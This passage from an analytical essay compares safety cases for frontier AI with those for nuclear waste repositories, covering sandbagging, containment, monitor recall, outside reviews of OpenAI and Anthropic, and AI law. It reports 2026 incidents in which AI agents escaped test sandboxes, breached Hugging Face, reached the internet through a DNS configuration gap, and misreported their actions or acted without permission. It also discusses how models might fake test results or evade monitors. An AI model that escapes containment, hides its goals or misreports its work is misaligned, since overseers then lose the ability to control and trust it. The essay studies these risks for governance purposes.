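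They recommend the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. They raise the rule because human extinction would count as an almost infinite harm in an ordinary risk assessment. But the rule also works only if someone first puts a finite value on what is at stake, because no cost is disproportionate to even a slight reduction in the risk of an infinite harm.

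### The two fields compared

Lee and colleagues contrast aircraft and nuclear plants, which have well-specified boundaries, with AI systems, whose behaviour changes with the prompt, the connected tools and any later training. Buhl and colleagues think it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a model that anyone can use for almost anything, and suggest that developers may have to write cases for particular applications instead. Repositories are harder to specify than aircraft, and the Nuclear Energy Agency conceded in 1999 that nobody can characterise a repository completely. But a sealed repository gains no new parts, whereas a model gains them whenever a customer connects it to more software.

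An analyst who measures diffusion through a centimetre of clay can calculate how long diffusion through 50 metres would take, because the equation is known. No known equation links an AI model's score on capture-the-flag tasks to the chance of an attack on a power grid. Buhl and colleagues write that even developers do not understand the inner workings of frontier models, and Lee and colleagues conclude that assurance has to rely more on comparison and statistics. Goemans and colleagues therefore chose a qualitative top claim, because they thought a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that nobody could yet deliver.

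According to Lee and colleagues, an aircraft's safety argument stays largely stable until the next design change, whereas an AI supplier may update a model without notifying the businesses that build on it. Those businesses cannot freeze the data, which was the Finnish remedy for inconsistent inputs. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving the safety case an expiry condition. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of better prompts and tools, plus extra training that uses up to a tenth of the original computing effort, and must write a new case once either allowance runs out. By comparison, STUK began to review Posiva's second application almost two years before Clymer and colleagues published their proposal, and finished in August 2026.

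Unlike copper, which corrodes the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues included sandbagging in their template but considered the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of it. Their main check was to train the model on examples of the task done well, hoping to bring out any hidden ability. Clymer and colleagues relied on the same method but noted that it could fail if there were too few examples, if the model knew another way to do the task, or if an advanced model resisted the training. They thought researchers did not yet understand when the method works.

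Every regulator in the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2000 survey had done its own calculations. For AI, Buhl and colleagues propose that reviewers reproduce selected capability tests, which requires scarce expertise and access to the model. Rerunning the developer's tests would repeat any mistakes in them, as with the Yucca Mountain infiltration model. Having outside testers write their own tasks and tools is closer to building an independent model of a repository.

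**Agreed limits.** Radiation regulators start from the same international recommendations, and the Swedish and French limits differ by a factor of about eighteen. In AI, Feakins and colleagues find no established standards from which a developer could derive safety requirements. The examples in the early papers show how open the question was. Clymer and colleagues mentioned a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe during a deployment, and Buhl and colleagues a chance of one in ten million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For a deployment lasting a year, these differ by a factor of 10,000. Neither group could have shown by experience that a system met the stricter figure. To be 95 per cent confident that a yearly probability is below 10⁻⁷, with no accidents on record, takes about

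3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years of operation

Repository designers cannot get that experience either, but they can calculate from known processes.

Lee and colleagues doubt that safety arguments based on deterministic tracing or on an understanding of components can fully apply to large neural networks, but they still want every risk, control and test result linked across versions. A developer can record the training data, code, prompts and score in enough detail for another team to repeat the test, as the Nuclear Energy Agency asked in 1997. But nobody can trace the score back through the network to the training material that produced the ability, or explain from the network's internal numbers why the model solved one task and failed the next.

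### Whether the transfer works

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He thinks that arguing a model is safe harms researchers' judgement, and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. This is Leveson's objection applied to AI. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is criticising the kind written at the end to confirm a decision. They describe good practice fairly, but the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry that already knew the method, so Greenblatt can reasonably expect a new industry under commercial pressure to do no better.

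Feakins and colleagues also argue that the transfer depends on AI authors adopting the techniques along with the name. Both 2024 papers recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them, and that reason disappears if only the name carries over. The argument is valid, but it leaves open which techniques can work for AI. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative ones to work poorly, including formal proofs of a program's correctness, which are already hard to apply to ordinary software.

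Buhl and colleagues defend extending safety cases to frontier AI on regulatory grounds. Fixed rules work when experts know which precautions are enough, and for frontier AI they don't. Developers know the most about their own systems, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to examine each safety case closely. But a regulator who knows too little to write rules may also know too little to find the flaw in a long argument. Buhl and colleagues accept this and call a capable reviewer essential.

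The nuclear comparison has broader support than safety cases do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that writers on domestic safety regulation are fairly optimistic that AI can build on proven frameworks. One idea they borrow is "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that certain risks stay below limits fixed in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for borrowing from nuclear institutions on the grounds that frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, which leaves five to ten large companies to govern. These are good reasons to think that a regulator could find and inspect the developers, but they have no bearing on whether a developer could prove that its model is safe.

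These papers draw comparisons with reactors, aircraft, cars, railways and oil platforms, but none sets out a comparison with repositories. The closest link is in Feakins and colleagues, who cite a 2004 Nuclear Energy Agency report on uncertainty for the general point that safety cases often have to deal with uncertainty.

Geological repositories would be a useful comparison for AI safety cases, particularly on misuse. Repository regulators generally prescribe a simplified drilling intrusion for applicants to assess. An AI safety case can make a similar assumption, such as an amateur attacker with $1,000 and a few weeks, but each developer can currently choose its own. If a regulator set the attacker's skill, budget and tools, outsiders could compare companies' results. The regulator would have to revise these assumptions often, because drillers hit the waste by accident, while attackers can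 read the assumptions and spend more than the assumed budget.

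## Safety cases at AI companies and in AI law, 2025 to 2026

At least two AI companies have gone beyond proposals. Since 2025, Anthropic has published arguments that its models are unlikely to sabotage human work, and it has let outsiders review several of these arguments. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, after its own agents broke out of their test environments that summer.

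### Why OpenAI wrote its guidelines

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the breach and the first signs that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well. Agents in this kind of training often have tools and can run code, so a model that has learned to cheat can do real damage.

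The new controls did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a gap in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address book, and got limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and had pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission.

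OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

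The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI authors treat a safety case as a way to decide on a release. OpenAI started earlier, during development, which partly answers that complaint.

### What each layer would have to show

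The technical part of the guidelines has three layers. Alignment training is meant to make the model act as intended, containment limits what the model can reach, and monitoring is meant to catch misbehavior if the other two fail.

For alignment training, the evidence would be records of what the model was trained on. Staff and AI agents would review the training tasks and fix those that a model can pass by cheating. They would also check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and decide how much of this behaviour would block the run. The software that scores the model should not have access to its written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that reveal misconduct.

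To gather evidence that containment works, OpenAI wants teams to use partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox (the sealed environment in which it runs) and the systems around it. It also wants to keep the record of everything agents do in write-once storage, so that neither agents nor employees can edit it later. The record would not include the staff's reasons for their choices.

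Monitoring needs evidence of recall, the share of harmful actions that the monitor detects. A tester can measure it by planting such actions. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 99 per cent of actions of that kind, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The result doesn't cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant. OpenAI also wants a time limit for answering priority alerts, after which the run pauses automatically. Under the rules it had adopted in August, staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false. The company estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing cost of whatever it covered.

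The safety case also needs an argument that the layers do not fail together. Suppose agents try 1,000 times to reach the internet, the sandbox stops 99 per cent of the attempts, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of the rest. Ten attempts succeed, and the expected number that go undetected is 0.1. But if the monitor relies on network logs, and the agents' route out leaves no trace in them, all ten go undetected. SKB had to deal with the same kind of dependence between layers at Forsmark, where a canister that has lost its clay also corrodes faster.

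### Who could stop a run

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of the review process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to a group of senior leaders that includes the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. A senior leader is personally responsible for the safety case, and it counts in that person's performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. The company must have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates it.

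The dissent is the "risk case" of Clymer and colleagues, except that its author works for the company. That is still more than the Nimrod had. But everyone with a veto also works for OpenAI, whose revenue depends on the next model. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would put the industry far ahead of where it is now. He wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to have vetoes too, and he wanted an attempt to count as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. The second proposal seems right, since the burst duct on a Nimrod in 2004 was a warning of this kind and nobody acted on it. He doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because it works by listing known problems. Repository designers have the same difficulty with their lists of FEPs.

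### What has happened since

OpenAI reported in November that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and the company has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to break out. A central control can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds. An internal advisory group and a committee of the board may review the decisions. The post does not argue that any particular model is safe, so it gives outsiders no chain of claims to trace.

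On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will see safety case documentation but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

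Apollo Research has the assignment closest to an audit of a safety case. Its six-person team will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its methods and list the questions it could not assess. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

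Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can meet and may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI argue that the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. They are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support much of their complaint.

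OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal practice for security holes, but with a flaw in a safety case, the public could hear of it only after the run has ended.

### One risk argument, link by link

Anthropic's sabotage reports are further along, because outsiders can read both the argument and a detailed review of it. In the first, a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed the argument that October. The next report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR rated each claim in it separately in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

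Anthropic listed eight routes to catastrophe, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, planting back doors in code and poisoning the training data of later models. For each it named the factors that reduce the risk and estimated how strong they were. METR agreed fully on five routes and mostly on the other three. Behind all eight stand four general claims:

| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | Does METR agree? | Evidence |
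|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals | Sufficient | Yes | Partly private: how training changed since Opus 4.5, and full results of scans of the training tasks |
| 2. Tests found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Yes | Public, but Anthropic told METR privately about faults in one test |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Uncertain | Public descriptions of simulated scenarios |
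| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Yes | Includes a small survey of Anthropic's staff |

Anthropic's first claim was that Opus 4.6 resembled Opus 4.5 closely enough in training and ability to be very unlikely to have such goals either. A reader cannot trace this claim to its source, because Anthropic told METR privately what had changed. METR thought the changes might be large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gave little assurance about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also used a model to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. METR first rated the limited information about these scans a significant problem, then a minor one after Anthropic sent more. The scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and staff did a basic check of those by hand.

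The published score behind the second claim was doubtful. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models when told to do it, then informed METR that the experiment had methodological problems and the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. Tracing the claim only as far as the published score would have led to a figure that Anthropic no longer trusted.

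The second claim also depends on the third, since clean results mean little if the model could have faked them. If a model with dangerous goals would pass the tests half the time, and a model without them always would, passing only halves the odds that the goals are there. Anthropic relied on new scenarios generated for each run, but METR expects models to recognise such scenarios as artificial. Most of the results in one set of these tests came from automatic grading by the older Opus 4.5. METR also pointed to cheating that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. I think this is the weakest part of the argument.

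On the fourth claim, METR objected that Anthropic had not shown what Opus 4.6 is unable to do. A small staff survey would not reliably detect a new ability, and Anthropic had made few predictions that a test could prove wrong. METR agreed with the claim anyway because it had its own measurements of the length of tasks the model can complete.

METR's access consisted mainly of the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. It found the redactions reasonable and thought they had little influence on its conclusions. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic had also supplied unredacted sample data from its alignment assessments (METR, 2025), which an auditor could compare with a reported result. METR marked the places where private material had shaped its judgement. It also published separate reviews of the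 February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR (2026) tells readers to start with the first. Publishing both reviews is good practice, because otherwise only the corrected argument would remain on record.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That record is fair evidence against frequent, visible failures, but a back door or poisoned training data could go unnoticed for much longer. A regulator deciding before release would not have that evidence.

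In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, citing "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the change reflected uncertainty. The incidents showed that the earlier absence of such incidents was weaker evidence of safety than it had seemed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in the August report, including exposing models' reasoning to pressure from graders and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. The first and fourth claims about Opus 4.6 depend on avoiding lapses of this kind.

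The August report includes a review by Claude. Anthropic gave the reviewer, an instance of its Mythos 5 model, access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, which is more access than METR listed for the Opus 4.6 review. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person, but it may share the faults it is looking for.

### What the law requires

No law in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires an AI developer to submit a safety case that a regulator must approve before use.

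| Law | What the developer has to do | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through its Code of Practice | Send the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report around the time of release | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours | No |
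| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo audits from 2028 | No |

The EU's Model Report comes closest to a safety case. A developer that signs the voluntary Code has to explain why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and when the explanation would no longer hold. Most large American developers have signed, but Meta refused. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore reject a developer's explanation, but usually only after the model is on sale. The AI Office normally receives the report without redactions, while the public may get a summary at most.

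California relies more on publicity. Under SB 53, the largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It does not assign any agency to judge whether a company's argument is sound, but the state's attorney general can still go to court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that he sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach and, by his count, 79 other incidents.

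Most of the dangerous moments of 2026 came before release, when these laws are weakest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match the Californian and European rules, covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. Training runs come under the September guidelines, which OpenAI can change at any time.

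Audits in Illinois could add an outside check, depending on what the auditors examine. If auditors only confirm that a company followed its own framework, they could miss a wrong result, as quality assurance could at Yucca Mountain. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, OpenAI and other companies agreed to have their safety controls independently assessed, but the accord is voluntary.

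### Reviewers and time

STUK spent more than four years on Posiva's second application, and its staff and outside experts put over 250 person-years into Onkalo from 2000 onwards. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, or two person-years. METR published its reviews of the Opus 4.6 report 29 days after the date of the report's first version. The comparison is partly unfair to the AI reviewers, because STUK's total includes supervising the construction of an underground plant. But a repository changes slowly enough for a regulator to build up a staff around it, whereas OpenAI was planning to replace Astra about a month after its release.

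Reviewers of AI companies also have too much to read. The three people who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in the end. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, but warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that developers should write safety cases, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

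There are few reviewers. METR reviews Anthropic's reports and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and a government regulator would need to hire from the same few laboratories. In October METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, which no company is required to grant.

### Should approval be compulsory?

One of the better arguments for compulsory approval comes from OpenAI, which complains that pausing training in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A legal requirement would hold every developer to the same rule. A regulator could also demand what METR had to request. Anthropic disclosed the faults in SHADE-Arena voluntarily. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its guardrails.

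The obvious objection is that review would take too long. A regulator that took as long as STUK would have approved Opus 4.6, first reviewed in February 2026, in about May 2030, long after anyone wanted it. No one proposes a review that long, and one of a few weeks looks feasible because companies already accept delays of that length. Anthropic held back the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any incident, and OpenAI gave up a release altogether. But a few weeks may not be enough for a useful review. METR needed about four weeks to find that an important claim lacked support, even with Anthropic's cooperation.

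The cost would include paying reviewers enough to keep them from joining the companies, and it would be hardest on small developers. A law can exempt them, as California's does from its heaviest duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The immature science is a more serious problem than cost or delay. METR could not decide whether Opus 4.6 was able to hide its goals, and nobody has an accepted method for deciding. A regulator that placed the burden of proof on the developer as strictly as the Swedish court did would have to refuse such a model. A lenient regulator would approve it on judgement, and the public would learn very little from the approval. Supporters of a licence can answer that a regulator should refuse a dangerous system when nobody can show that it is safe. That is consistent, but then they are arguing for a halt, and should present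 their argument that way.

Approval can also make people careless. If 5 of every 100 models are dangerous and reviewers catch 3, the other 2 go on sale with official approval. If companies and customers then drop precautions, and each of those 2 models does more than 2.5 times the harm it would otherwise have done, the public is worse off than with no review. The figures are invented, but they show why regulators have to guard against this carelessness and why monitoring should continue after approval.

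A staged system would avoid some of this. A regulator could set hold points for AI capability, like those ASNR proposed for building Cigéo. OpenAI proposed a similar staged system on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI left open who would enforce the thresholds and what governments would do.

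OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories' values are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that the values OpenAI has published come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator would have to be able to make the measurement itself before it could hold a company to such a threshold.
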